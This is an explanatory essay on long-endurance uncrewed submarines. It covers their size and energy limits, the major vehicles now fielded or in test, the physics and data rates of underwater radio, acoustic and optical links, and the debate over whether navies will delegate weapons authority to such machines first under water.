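# Long-endurance uncrewed submarines: communication limits and the delegation of authority to machines

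## The vehicles, their missions and what autonomy means for them

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is any submersible without people aboard. The term covers robots on a cable, survey craft that two people can lift over the side of a boat, and vessels as long as a small crewed submarine. The largest class, the extra-large UUV or XLUUV, weighs roughly ten tonnes or more, usually launches from a pier, and can stay out for days or weeks. For much of that time its owners cannot reach it, because seawater stops ordinary radio. A navy must therefore decide before launch how much the machine may decide alone.

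*Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, starts its history of uncrewed underwater vehicles in the 1950s, when the US Office of Naval Research paid for a research vehicle called SPURV. The University of Washington operated it until 1979, steering it by sound. It could dive to 3,000 m and run for four hours. The oil industry then developed remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) for work too deep for divers. Underwater gliders, which have no propeller and move by changing their buoyancy, appeared around 1990 to take measurements for oceanographers.

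The US Navy's master plan of 2000, revised in 2004, set out nine missions for UUVs: surveillance, mine countermeasures, anti-submarine warfare (finding, following and, in war, destroying submarines), inspection of underwater objects, oceanography, service as a communications or navigation relay, delivery of payloads, information operations, and strikes on urgent targets. Two decades later, according to Furgolle, navies mainly use UUVs for surveillance and mine countermeasures. Neither mission requires the vehicle to attack a ship.

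### Size, energy and speed

The same planners sorted UUVs by weight. Furgolle's version of their scheme, with his examples, runs as follows.

| Class | Weight | Usual launch point | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | up to 50 kg | ship or boat | REMUS 100 |
| Light | about 250 kg | ship | REMUS 600 |
| Heavy | about 1.5 tons | ship or pier | Bluefin-21 |
| Large, including XLUUVs | 10 tons or more | pier or specialised ship | Orca |

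The labels for the largest vehicles are loose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023), the US Navy counts a vehicle as an XLUUV if its diameter exceeds 84 inches (2.1 m), which makes it too wide to launch from a crewed submarine. The defence publisher Janes calls China's AJX002 an XLUUV, though it estimates the diameter at only 1 to 1.5 m. Furgolle also puts Australia's Ghost Shark in the class, though he gives its weight as 3 tons, well under his own ten-ton minimum. Either that figure is wrong or the label describes a role (long missions, launch from shore) more than size.

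Size matters mostly because of energy. UUVs generally run on batteries, and the power that it takes to push a hull through water rises with about the cube of its speed. Suppose a vehicle stores energy *E*, spends a constant power *P* on its computers and sensors, and needs *kv*³ to move at speed *v*. Its range is then

*R* = *Ev* / (*P* + *kv*³).

If propulsion takes most of the energy, doubling the speed cuts the range to about a quarter. Going very slowly also shortens the range, because the electronics keep draining the battery while the vehicle covers little distance. The range is longest at the speed where propulsion draws half as much power as the electronics. Most UUVs cruise at 5 to 10 knots. A vessel twice as long and of the same shape goes roughly twice as far at the same speed, because it has eight times the volume for batteries but only about four times the surface area creating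 drag.

At 5 knots a vehicle covers 120 nautical miles a day. Baird Maritime's *XV Excalibur* gives a range of 1,000 nautical miles for the British XLUUV of that name, enough for a voyage of just over eight days at that speed, including the return leg. Naval News' *China’s New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* estimates about the same range for AJX002, "but possibly significantly more". Boeing's Echo Voyager, a 50-ton commercial vehicle, has a stated range of up to 6,500 nautical miles, or nearly eight weeks at 5 knots.

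Payload takes up room that batteries could use. To make more space, Boeing lengthens Echo Voyager from 51 feet to 85 (about 26 m) with a 34-foot payload section that adds some 2,000 cubic feet. Nuclear power would remove the energy limit, but Furgolle considers the energy plants of crewed submarines too bulky or too unsafe for small uncrewed craft. He discusses Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, as an exception. It is reportedly 22 m long, and its reactor probably suits a short burst better than a patrol.

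Slow vehicles also take a long time to arrive, so Furgolle sees value in carrying them close to where they will work. Transport limits their size, however. He regards 12 m as a realistic maximum length for a vehicle that has to travel by ship, aircraft or road, and the cranes on ordinary ships lift only one or two tons. He expects XLUUVs to remain a minority in most fleets because small and medium vehicles handle surveillance and mine clearance well enough and cost far less.

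### The large vehicles and what they carry

Some of the best-known large vehicles are test craft. Britain's Excalibur is 12 m long and officially displaces 19 tonnes, though Baird Maritime gives 25. The Submarine Delivery Agency, a government body, developed it with the firm MSubs and announced its handover to the Royal Navy in December 2025 in *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*. Excalibur is meant to build trust in autonomy and test payloads and missions during two years of sea trials. The project cost about £15.4 million.

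France is at a similar stage. Its procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), gave the shipbuilder Naval Group a framework agreement for an uncrewed combat vehicle demonstrator on 28 December 2023, according to the DGA's *Signature d’un accord-cadre pour la conception d’un démonstrateur de drone sous-marin* (2024). Naval Group says the aim is to evaluate technologies against the French Navy's main use cases, and Janes' *Naval Group to develop UCUV prototype for French Navy* puts the planned prototype at 10 m. An earlier Naval Group demonstrator finished sea trials in late 2023. According to a French press report that Furgolle cites, the company's large vehicle was in its first trials with the navy by October 2025.

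Ghost Shark, which the American firm Anduril developed for Australia, is further along. Press reports in Furgolle's notes describe a September 2025 plan for a A$1.7 billion fleet and a first delivery to the Australian Navy by that November. He lists its planned uses as detecting and fighting submarines, which does not establish what weapons, if any, it carries.

Minelaying is the clearest case of armament so far. The US Navy plans to lay mines with Orca, which Boeing based on Echo Voyager. The Navy funded five prototypes in fiscal year 2019 and later added a sixth vehicle for testing and training. As of December 2023, the Congressional Research Service reported delays in testing and delivery, and no further purchases before fiscal year 2026. Orca is intended to carry the Hammerhead, a planned mine that would be tethered to the seabed and contain an anti-submarine torpedo. China showed its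 AJX002 at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where the official commentary called it a minelaying system. It is about 20 m long and, based on Naval News's reading of the photographs, carries a small sonar for avoiding obstacles but no sensors for finding enemy ships. It cannot hover, and its turning circle is probably hundreds of metres wide. Janes thinks it is also likely to have reconnaissance, anti-submarine and perhaps strike missions, which is hard to reconcile with so few sensors unless the vehicle comes in other versions.

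The evidence on torpedoes is thinner. Furgolle reports that an XLUUV which China revealed in 2023 has torpedo tubes, and he cites a report of November 2025 on a first torpedo test from Indonesia's uncrewed KSOT. The two largest Chinese craft are another matter. When Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized ‘XXL’ Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* described them in September 2025, it put both at 40 to 42 m and inferred their armament from their size: a crewed submarine that long typically holds eight heavyweight torpedoes. Nobody has published a picture of a torpedo going in or out. (Furgolle gives the 2023 vehicle a length of over 40 m, but his footnote for the figure leads to this report, on craft that came to light only in January 2025.)

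A year later, Sutton's *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (2026) gave the lengths as 35 and 45 m and reported that the craft were being tested off Hainan, probably as competing designs. The changed figures show that dimensions analysts take from satellite images can be unreliable, and most public knowledge of these craft comes from this one analyst. In *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles*, an overview on his website Covert Shores, he forecasts that China will arm its XLUUVs with torpedoes far sooner than its competitors.

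More recently, he found a ship under construction in Shanghai with a stern cradle that lowers into the water and a hangar with room for perhaps four of the big vehicles. He can find no plausible use for it except as their mothership. *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) reported a smaller ship of the same kind from a yard in Guangzhou in October 2026. If both men are right, China has avoided Furgolle's 12 m limit by building special ships, and it is investing in the vehicles as a future part of its fleet.

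### Endurance, mission autonomy and authority

Engineers often use "autonomy" to mean endurance, the time a machine can run without refuelling, recharging or recovery. Mission autonomy is the ability to carry out a mission, and adapt it to events, without outside data or instructions. A vehicle can have long endurance and little mission autonomy, or the reverse. A glider stays at sea for a long time on very little power but mostly follows its plan. France's F21 torpedo, which Furgolle cites as an example of improving tactical decision-making by machines, runs for only a small fraction of that time.

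Mission authority is different again. It is permission for a machine to decide, within set limits, how a whole mission proceeds, including whether and whom to attack if it has weapons. A navy can withhold that permission from a vehicle that would use it well, and it can grant it to one that would use it badly. Authority also comes in degrees, and six rungs cover most of the ground:

1. **Remote control.** A person directs the vehicle throughout. In August 2025 the Royal Navy controlled Excalibur, in British waters, from a centre in Australia more than 10,000 miles from the vessel's home port. The SDA gives no details of the link or of how closely the operators steered.
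2. **A pre-programmed route.** People fix the path before departure and the vehicle follows it. AJX002 probably belongs here. This is an inference from its lack of sensors, since China has published nothing about its software.
3. **Adapting the route.** The vehicle changes its path to avoid obstacles or to suit the conditions it meets. Naval Group's demonstrator is the nearest example among the large vehicles. According to Defense Mirror's *France’s DGA Asks Naval Group to Develop Unmanned Combat Underwater Vehicle*, the company's decision software, ADMP, adapts to "tactical hazards" without remote control.
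4. **Choosing tasks.** The vehicle decides what to do next, for instance to break off a survey and follow a contact. ADMP's advertised ability to accomplish missions independently would reach this far, but that is the maker's description of its product and no trial result.
5. **Choosing targets.** The vehicle picks out what to attack and a person approves or refuses. None of the vehicles above has publicly shown this.
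6. **Deciding to attack.** The vehicle selects the target and uses the weapon with no further approval. Here too the public record has no confirmed case among these vehicles.

Furgolle thinks the move from automation to real autonomy underwater has barely begun, which fits the lower half of this ladder. Today's autonomous vehicles plan routes, avoid obstacles, and can classify a sonar contact and report it in a short acoustic message, but they are still largely pre-programmed and react within parameters that people have set.

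The rungs describe a mission better than they describe a vehicle. Excalibur carries autonomy software, so it could carry out a task under an operator's control one day and by itself the next. A vehicle operating on a low rung can still be dangerous. AJX002 may do no more than follow a plotted route, but it leaves behind mines that wait for a ship and detonate without human approval. Naval News describes the vehicle as only a transport and the mine as the intelligent weapon. Any assessment of how much authority a navy has delegated therefore has to cover the payload as well as the vehicle.

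### Missile submarines and the question at issue

A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles. An attacker can target an enemy's missile silos and bomber bases first because it knows where they are, but it cannot aim at a submarine it cannot find. A state with an SSBN on patrol can therefore expect to be able to retaliate even after a nuclear attack, which strategists call second-strike capability. A rival who knows this has much less reason to strike.

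The arrangement depends on concealment. A machine that could follow an SSBN for weeks would weaken it, and a government's belief that a machine could do this might weaken it too, even if the belief was wrong. Most of the large vehicles described above are planned for anti-submarine warfare or likely to be used for it. Some may also support SSBNs. Furgolle reports that France wants to evaluate whether its combat demonstrator could support its nuclear deterrent at sea.

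The question is whether militaries will give machines authority over whole missions, including the use of weapons, under water before they do so anywhere else, and what would follow if they did so near SSBNs. Some think they will, because a vehicle that nobody can contact must decide for itself or be of little use. Sceptics answer that undersea autonomy is too immature and that people will keep the decision to use weapons. A third group thinks navies delegated the decision to attack long ago, since they have for generations laid mines and fired homing torpedoes that attack without a further order. Others expect the change to come first in the air and on land, where jamming, the deliberate disruption of radio links, already gives armies at war a more pressing reason to let weapons act alone than seawater does.

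## What seawater does to communication

How much an uncrewed submarine must decide alone depends on how completely the sea cuts it off, which varies with its depth, its distance from the nearest receiver, and the risk of detection its owners accept. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) states the usual engineering view that acoustic links are so slow, delayed and noisy that a submerged vehicle has to make its planning and control decisions on board. This is plainly right for steering round a rock, but an order to attack may be only a few bits long, and whether a person can give it in time depends on the link's actual data rate, delay and error rate.

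### Why radio fades

Seawater conducts electricity. When a radio wave enters it, the wave's electric field pushes the dissolved sodium and chloride ions back and forth, and their motion turns the wave's energy into heat. Physicists measure the effect by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 1/*e* of its starting value, or about 37 per cent. In a good conductor it is

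*δ* = 1 / √(π*fμσ*),

where *f* is the frequency in hertz, *μ* the magnetic permeability (for seawater, practically the vacuum value of 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and *σ* the conductivity. The usual average for seawater, according to *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* (2021), is 4 siemens per metre. The skin depth then comes to 29 m at 76 Hz, 1.8 m at 20 kHz and 0.25 m at 1 MHz, a frequency in the AM broadcast band. At 50 MHz it is down to 3.8 cm, according to *Surface Wave-Based Underwater Radio Communication* (2018), and satellite links use higher frequencies still.

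A signal loses 8.7 decibels with every skin depth it travels, which leaves about a seventh of its power each time. At a depth of 10 m, a 20 kHz signal has lost 49 decibels and retains roughly one part in 76,000 of its power. A 1 MHz signal has lost 345 decibels at the same depth, which no transmitter could make up. A 76 Hz signal has lost only 30 decibels at 100 m.

According to a rule of thumb in the textbook *Introduction to Electromagnetic Theory and the Physics of Conducting Solids* (2017), a wave has practically vanished after one skin depth, so a submarine at 10 m would need a frequency below about 630 Hz. Navies can use higher frequencies because they transmit with so much power. In the 1990s, the American station at Cutler, Maine, transmitted at 24 kHz with up to 1,000 kilowatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*.

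Two radio bands are low enough in frequency to reach submerged submarines. Very low frequency (VLF) runs from 3 to 30 kHz, and engineers use extremely low frequency (ELF) loosely for signals of tens or hundreds of hertz. According to the U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site Clam Lake, Wisconsin* (2001), VLF penetrates tens of feet of seawater, and the Navy's own 76 Hz ELF system reached hundreds of feet. That system needed two sites, in Wisconsin and Michigan. The Wisconsin site alone had more than 28 miles of overhead line, but the two sites together radiated only eight watts. The Navy shut them down in 2004. Russia, China and India have also built ELF stations.

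Low frequencies also carry very little data. In an early test that MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes, a submerged submarine in the North Atlantic received a message from a transmitter in the United States that radiated less than one watt. The data rate was 0.03 bits per second, or one bit every 33 seconds.

There may be a partial exception near the seabed. *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* reports a numerical calculation, not a sea trial, in which a 10 kHz signal follows the boundary between water and sand and a good receiver detects it about 500 m away. If the result holds up, the effect would help a vehicle passing close to a station on the bottom, but not one in open water.

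### Sound and light

For longer distances underwater, engineers use sound. It travels through seawater at about 1,500 m/s, some 200,000 times slower than radio in air, so a signal takes about two-thirds of a second to travel each kilometre. Seawater absorbs more of the sound as its frequency rises. Thorp's formula, a standard approximation, gives a loss of about 0.07 decibels per kilometre at 1 kHz, 1.2 at 10 kHz and 34 at 100 kHz. Over 100 km, absorption weakens a 1 kHz signal by 7 decibels and a 10 kHz signal by nearly 120, in addition to the loss from spreading.

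A long-range link therefore has to use low frequencies, where the available band is narrow and carries few bits per second. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (Xu, Lou and Alouini, 2026) puts ordinary acoustic links at 1 to 10 kilobits per second, with ranges of up to tens of kilometres. For 100 km or more, *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (Xu, Irigoien and Alouini, 2024) gives a maximum of 1 kilobit per second. Signals between 1 and 10 kHz typically carry tens to hundreds of bits per second.

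The signal also arrives several times, because sound bounces off the surface and the bottom and each path has a different length. In shallow water, the echoes of a single pulse can continue for more than 100 milliseconds, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026). For one recording in the *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026), made off Rhode Island in June 2010, researchers lowered a transmitter from a moving vessel and sent about 5,000 symbols per second to a moored receiver 3 to 7 km away. At that rate, an echo that arrives 100 milliseconds late overlaps a symbol sent 500 places later. The vessel moved at up to 1.5 m/s, a thousandth of the speed of sound in water, which is enough to stretch or compress a one-second message by five symbols. The same motion would stretch or compress a radio signal in air by only five parts in a billion.

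Furgolle notes that low-frequency sound travels far but bends, because temperature, pressure and salinity change with depth, often in layers. A vehicle in a zone that the sound curves around can receive nothing, while another farther away receives the signal well. In *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with three vehicles in about 100 m of water off La Spezia, Italy. A lead vehicle measures how the speed of sound varies with depth, calculates the best depth for communication and sends it to the others. Moving to that depth improved reception when the vehicles were about 1 km apart, a short distance for a vehicle with a range of 1,000 nautical miles, but made almost no difference when they were closer together.

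Light can carry far more data, but only over a very short distance. Blue-green light passes best through clear ocean water, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* reports rates above 1 gigabit per second over 100 m in optimal conditions. Xu, Lou and Alouini put the range at only tens of metres. Murky water absorbs and scatters the beam, and the transmitter and receiver have to point at each other, so optical links suit vehicles that are meeting each other or visiting a docking station.

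The links compare roughly as follows. The satellite rates are order-of-magnitude estimates because they depend on the antenna and the service.

| Link | Reach | Data rate | Delay | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic, ordinary | up to tens of km | 1–10 kbit/s | 7 s per 10 km | Others can hear and locate the sender |
| Acoustic, long-range | 100 km or more | at most 1 kbit/s, often far less | 67 s per 100 km | Higher for the sender, which must be loud; none for a silent listener |
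| Optical | tens of metres, about 100 m at best | up to 1 Gbit/s or more | negligible | Low, but both ends must meet |
| VLF from shore | thousands of km, to tens of feet deep | 50 bit/s per channel | travel negligible; up to hours in the queue | Low, though the vehicle or its antenna must stay shallow |
| ELF from shore | almost worldwide, to hundreds of feet deep | 0.03 bit/s in one test | hours for a short message | Very low |
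| Satellite | worldwide, with an antenna above water | kbit/s to Mbit/s | usually under a second, once the antenna is up | High: radar or cameras may find the mast, and receivers may locate the signal |

### A contact report and a sonar image

Suppose a vehicle has a 100-bit-per-second acoustic link to a command post 100 km away, which is generous for a battery-powered craft but within the figures above. The vehicle detects a ship and sends a 200-bit report. Latitude and longitude to about a metre take up 49 bits, which leaves enough for the time, the ship's course and speed, a guess at its type and an error check. The vehicle takes 2 seconds to send the report, and the sound takes about 67 seconds to reach the command post.

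An order to attack, or to leave the ship alone, takes about as long to reach the vehicle. The whole exchange takes a little over two minutes, plus the time the person needs to decide. A ship making 15 knots moves about 1 km in two minutes, which matters for aiming but would not stop the vehicle from finding the ship again.

A link that can carry short orders may be too slow to carry the evidence behind a decision. If the person wants to see the sonar image before deciding, a 1-megabyte file (8 million bits) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to send at 100 bits per second. By then the ship has gone some 330 nautical miles. A transmitter drawing 200 watts would use 4.4 kilowatt-hours to send the image, and any hostile submarine in the area would have most of a day to find the source of the noise.

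The limit is less severe in practice, because the vehicle can send only part of an image. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels in sixteen shades of grey contains about 16,000 bits and takes under three minutes to send. Xu, Lou and Alouini recommend reducing data in a similar way for civilian ocean sensors, with each device refining its raw measurements in steps until it has only an event to report, such as an unusual tremor. This can save a lot of energy and time. In a weapons decision, however, the person would see only what the vehicle's software had selected and could not check what it had discarded. If the software had misclassified a fishing boat, the person might not notice the error in an image 64 pixels across.

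Real small vehicles have links of about this quality. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet built with US Navy funding and tested in Utah lakes. Its acoustic modems send 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bits per second. Each vehicle answers a request with a 28-byte message giving its estimated position, depth and status. An operator watches the replies on a screen but can send only one command, to abort the mission. The team plans to add others, such as surfacing or loitering. These are research craft with a base cost under $3,000, so their limits are not those of a navy's best equipment. Still, an abort command is an obvious one to build first, since it fits in a few bits and the operator doesn't need to see a sonar image before sending it.

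### Orders that the vehicle cannot answer

Often the link works in one direction only. A shore station can reach a submerged vehicle by VLF because it has a transmitter of hundreds of kilowatts and an enormous antenna, which would not fit inside a submarine. Furgolle gives antenna lengths from several kilometres to several thousand kilometres and concludes that the method does not suit small vehicles, which is true of transmitting. Receiving takes much less equipment. The submarine in the Lincoln Laboratory test received through a wire trailed behind it.

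The US Navy treats VLF as a broadcast, which its training manual *Electronics Technician* defines as a one-way transmission with no reply required. In the system described by the Federation of American Scientists, each station sent up to four channels of 50 bits per second, in a continuous sequence of prioritised messages that normally lasted two hours. In that time one channel carries 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes, which is ample for orders to many submarines but too little for a megabyte-sized image.

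A vehicle that stays shallow, or keeps an antenna shallow, can receive broadcast orders without transmitting, but its commander gets no acknowledgement and cannot ask what it has found. If nothing happens, the vehicle may have been too deep to receive the order, or it may have flooded and sunk. A recall order carries the same uncertainty. Broadcasts suit orders that make sense whatever the vehicle's circumstances, such as orders to return, move to another area or hold fire. An order to attack a particular ship works only if the commander already knows about the ship from another source, such as an aircraft or satellite, and the vehicle can match the description to what its sensors detect.

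The US Navy used ELF largely to tell a submarine to come up and open a faster link. It has since looked for an acoustic way to do the same for uncrewed craft. Navy SBIR's *Long-Range Acoustic Communications System* (2023), a request to small companies, specifies a transmitter that can page submerged vehicles up to 100 km away in shallow water and up to 200 km away in shallow-to-deep water. That range requires a very loud source, above 190 decibels on the underwater scale. The system must deliver 125 bytes on a 12-hour cycle, an average of 0.023 bits per second, which is slower than the old ELF test. It must also send bursts of up to 64 bytes when necessary. According to the request, no company sold a system that did this between two submerged points without a relay at the surface. The 100-bit-per-second link in the worked example is therefore better than what the Navy asked for at such distances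 in 2023.

The power figures in the same request suggest that continuous listening can use far more energy than sending a short report. As a guide, the request allows 200 watts for transmitting and 10 watts for receiving. At the example's rate, sending the 200-bit report would take 400 joules, which the receiver uses in 40 seconds. Listening continuously for eight days takes nearly 2 kilowatt-hours. A large vehicle can supply that much energy, but a small one may have to listen only at set times, so a commander with an urgent order would have to wait for the next listening period.

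### Masts, buoys and relays

The simplest way for an uncrewed submarine to communicate is to come up and raise an antenna above the water, where it can use satellites. Underwater gliders routinely surface to upload their data and collect new instructions (Xu, Irigoien and Alouini). This is riskier for a warship, because an enemy's radar can detect the mast and a radio transmission can give away the position of the vehicle under it. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet on ELF describes the same problem for crewed submarines, which have to restrict their depth and speed while they use an antenna at or near the surface. Coming up also interrupts whatever the vehicle was doing at depth, including following a target.

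A buoy on a cable lets the vehicle stay submerged, but the cable limits how deep and how fast it can go, and the buoy may be visible. Furgolle considers masts, buoys and towed antennas poorly suited to small platforms. XLUUVs have more room for them.

Crewed submarines can also release an expendable buoy that floats up, waits, transmits a recorded message and sinks. With a delay of four hours, a vehicle travelling at 5 knots would be 20 nautical miles away when the buoy began to transmit. The vehicle's owners would receive a four-hour-old position report and could not reply. Each buoy also takes up space, and a vehicle that has used its last one can no longer send messages this way.

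Other relays, such as moored buoys, stay in place. A buoy can receive sound from below and pass the message on by radio, and according to Xu, Lou and Alouini it can run for six months or more on solar power and batteries. This works well for an offshore oil field, but in contested water the owner must first get the buoy there, and someone may then remove it.

A second vehicle can serve as the relay. Cosimo and colleagues review several schemes in which vehicles move to fill gaps in a network, and mention a field experiment in Norway in which vehicles detected a loss of contact and moved until they regained it. Other vehicles carry data physically from one place to another. At 5 knots, a vehicle needs nearly 11 hours to carry 100 gigabytes of recordings over 100 km. That is equivalent to about 20 megabits per second, thousands of times the data rate of an acoustic link over that distance.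 The vehicle could then transfer the recordings optically in about 13 minutes if the water were clear and both vehicles held position. The drawbacks are the propulsion energy required, which Cosimo and colleagues also identify as the weakness of early plans for vehicles that patrolled the gaps, and the cost of buying the extra vehicle.

Nodes on the seabed save that energy because they do not move. A Navy request on the contracting site G2Xchange describes cylinders 19 inches across and 51 inches long, weighing up to 1,000 pounds, which could hold acoustic modems, navigation aids, sensors or data storage. Such nodes could listen for submarines as well as communicate with vehicles. But a typical scientific node stores only 100 to 500 watt-hours, by Xu, Lou and Alouini's figures, and has to last for months. At a steady 10 watts, listening alone would exhaust 500 watt-hours in 50 hours. Nodes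 therefore sleep most of the time, and a vehicle has to wake one before using it, which takes extra transmissions and makes more noise. Somebody also has to lay the nodes in advance where vehicles will need them.

Relay chains offer limited speed gains for large files. In a chain of ten 10 km hops, each running at 1,000 bits per second, a 1-megabyte image takes 2.2 hours per hop if every node waits for the complete image before passing it on. The whole journey then takes 22 hours, the same as the direct link in the example. Splitting the image into packets, so that several can move along the chain at once, cuts this to several hours, but neighbouring nodes must take turns transmitting to avoid interference. The main benefits of relays are range and reliability. A short report can cross a sea too wide for any single modem, and it can take another route if a node fails.

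The US Navy wants a network of this type. In February 2026 its research centre NIWC Pacific published *Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems (NEREUS)* (2026), a call for prototypes that gave companies sixteen days to respond. NEREUS will add routing to acoustic equipment the Navy already uses, so that messages can pass through several stations instead of just between two. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy eyes extended subsea network to link up its arsenal* (2026), it should connect uncrewed vehicles with fixed and mobile sensors across wide areas, and the work includes a demonstration at sea. Shephard Media's *US Navy to develop an undersea networking capability to support UUV operations* also lists crewed submarines as users.

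If NEREUS works, some vehicles that are now out of contact will be able to receive an order or send a contact report. Since it keeps the existing acoustic hardware, it probably won't make any single hop much faster, and a person at the far end would still receive little data to review. The Navy asked for mature technology, which suggests that it expects a usable network fairly soon, but it is still at the stage of requesting prototypes.

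### Silence imposed and silence chosen

Much of an underwater vehicle's isolation is its operators' choice. On most days, most vehicles could surface within minutes and make contact, but they stay submerged to avoid detection. Physical limits alone prevent communication when a vehicle is deep, far from any relay and unable to surface, for example under Arctic ice.

Acoustic transmission involves a similar choice. In his August 2025 article *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets*, Strachan warns that an unprotected signal can expose the presence or position of a submarine, a UUV or a seabed installation, even if the enemy cannot read the message. He describes ways to reduce the risk. A vehicle can send short, irregular bursts, use no more power than it needs, or aim a narrow beam at the receiver. Some systems imitate dolphin clicks or the crackle of snapping shrimp. Others spread the signal over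 many frequencies so that it resembles background noise to anyone without the key.

Concealment of this kind lowers an already low data rate. The Rhode Island researchers probed their channel with a repeating sequence of 2,047 symbols. If a vehicle spread each bit over a sequence of that length, a receiver that knew the sequence could add the symbols together and, in ideal conditions, detect a signal some 33 decibels weaker than it otherwise could. At 5,000 symbols per second, the vehicle would then send about 2.4 bits per second, and the 200-bit contact report would take 82 seconds instead of 2. That delay is tolerable for a report, but the sonar image would take more than a month. Strachan also cautions that these methods depend heavily on local temperature, salinity, noise and the shape of the seabed, so a commander cannot be sure how well a signal is hidden on a given day.

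This distinction matters to the argument that an underwater vehicle must have authority to attack because nobody can reach it. If physics prevents communication, a navy can either delegate the decision or keep the vehicle from attacking. If the navy has chosen silence, it can also require the vehicle to come up, or send a short acoustic message, and ask whether to attack. The answer could arrive within minutes, and by satellite the person deciding could also see the sonar image, provided that nobody was jamming the link. By asking, the vehicle might lose surprise, lose its target or be destroyed. A navy may well decide that the risk is too high, particularly in a war, but it would be weighing stealth against human control, and another navy with the same vehicle could decide differently.

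## The view that machines will first receive mission authority under water

A navy that keeps its vehicle silent must still settle what the vehicle may do when it finds something. Some analysts expect navies to give machines authority over whole missions, and to do it under water before anyone does it in the air or on land. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can supervise a vehicle continuously during a submerged mission of several weeks.
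2. Any message that the vehicle sends to ask for instructions may reveal where it is.
3. Some missions lose their value if the vehicle has to wait for permission, because the target leaves or strikes first.
4. Few civilians travel under water, so a machine is less likely to kill one by mistake there than on land.
5. Navies already accept independent action at sea, both from captains out of contact and from mines and homing torpedoes.

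If all five hold, delegation brings a larger military gain and meets weaker objections under water than elsewhere, so the pressure to delegate is strongest there.

### The claim in 2015 and in 2026

An early version of this view appears in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It reports that experts thought fully autonomous weapons were likely to appear first in the relatively "uncluttered" maritime environment, and that some people saw the sea as a low-risk place to try them out. UNIDIR warned that weapons accepted at sea could then spread, as the Aegis missile-defence system had already moved from ships to land.

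In a footnote, UNIDIR's paper supports the experts' prediction by citing *Automated warfare*, in which Lucas, an American military ethicist, makes a milder claim. He expected "some of the most promising future developments in military robotics" to come in the maritime and underwater environment, and gave surface combat and anti-submarine warfare as examples. He was writing about robots in general, and didn't predict there that weapons that choose their own targets would appear at sea first. Lucas reviewed UNIDIR's paper before publication, however, so he presumably had no strong objection to how it cited him.

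Lucas went further a year later in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, written with the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow and Lucas (2016) called naval operations "the next frontier" for robotic weapons and argued that if robots ever become able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, it will be in war on and under the sea. This is probably the fullest published case for the view, although the article also lists many obstacles to it.

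Officers who discussed undersea vehicles in 2026 made narrower claims. According to New Atlas' *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch*, Britain's Excalibur launched an exercise version of the American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland, seven months after the project won approval. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said the test "validates our shared vision for true interchangeability", meaning that allies can use one another's weapons and vehicles. Udinmwen (2026), in *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine*, likewise presents it as a test of allied weapon compatibility. The launch matters to the argument because it shows that a 19-tonne vehicle can now carry and release a 1.7-tonne torpedo, but it does not show whether a person or the vehicle's software gave the command to fire.

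AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems May Take Man Out of Minefields for U.S. Navy* (2026) reports that David Chase, a retired captain who works on expeditionary warfare for the Navy's headquarters staff, sees autonomous systems replacing people in countering mines. That work is dangerous, but the targets have nobody inside. Captain James L. Clark, who commands a naval special warfare task force, told a conference in May that the "human is going to tell the machine" what to do, according to *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026).

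Sam Tangredi, a retired captain who teaches at the US Naval War College, comes closer to the view. In Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*, he argues that uncrewed systems in wartime will have to make lethal decisions without direct human input. He includes aircraft such as the Triton, a large drone, so his argument supports delegation in war generally rather than at sea in particular.

The naval analyst David Strachan, whose company writes fictional scenarios of future conflict, makes an argument specific to undersea warfare. In *Prepare for Autonomous Undersea Conflict*, he predicts that vehicles that hunt other uncrewed vehicles will need highly advanced AI because they will have to make very fast decisions while out of contact. He concedes that such combat is, for now, "the stuff of science fiction".

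### Supervision and stealth

A long mission rules out continuous supervision, but a navy may not need it. *Next-Generation Unmanned Undersea Systems* (2016), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, held that a person could still supervise the vehicle even in missions requiring more autonomy. The vehicle could use an underwater link, or surface periodically and use radio or a laser. Surfacing for ten minutes a day would take up 0.7 per cent of the mission.

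Longer missions also make contact more necessary. UNIDIR points out that a government may change its strategy, or the war may end, while a vehicle lies in wait. Without contact, the vehicle would keep following its old orders, and its owners could not tell whether it still worked as designed or whether someone had interfered with it.

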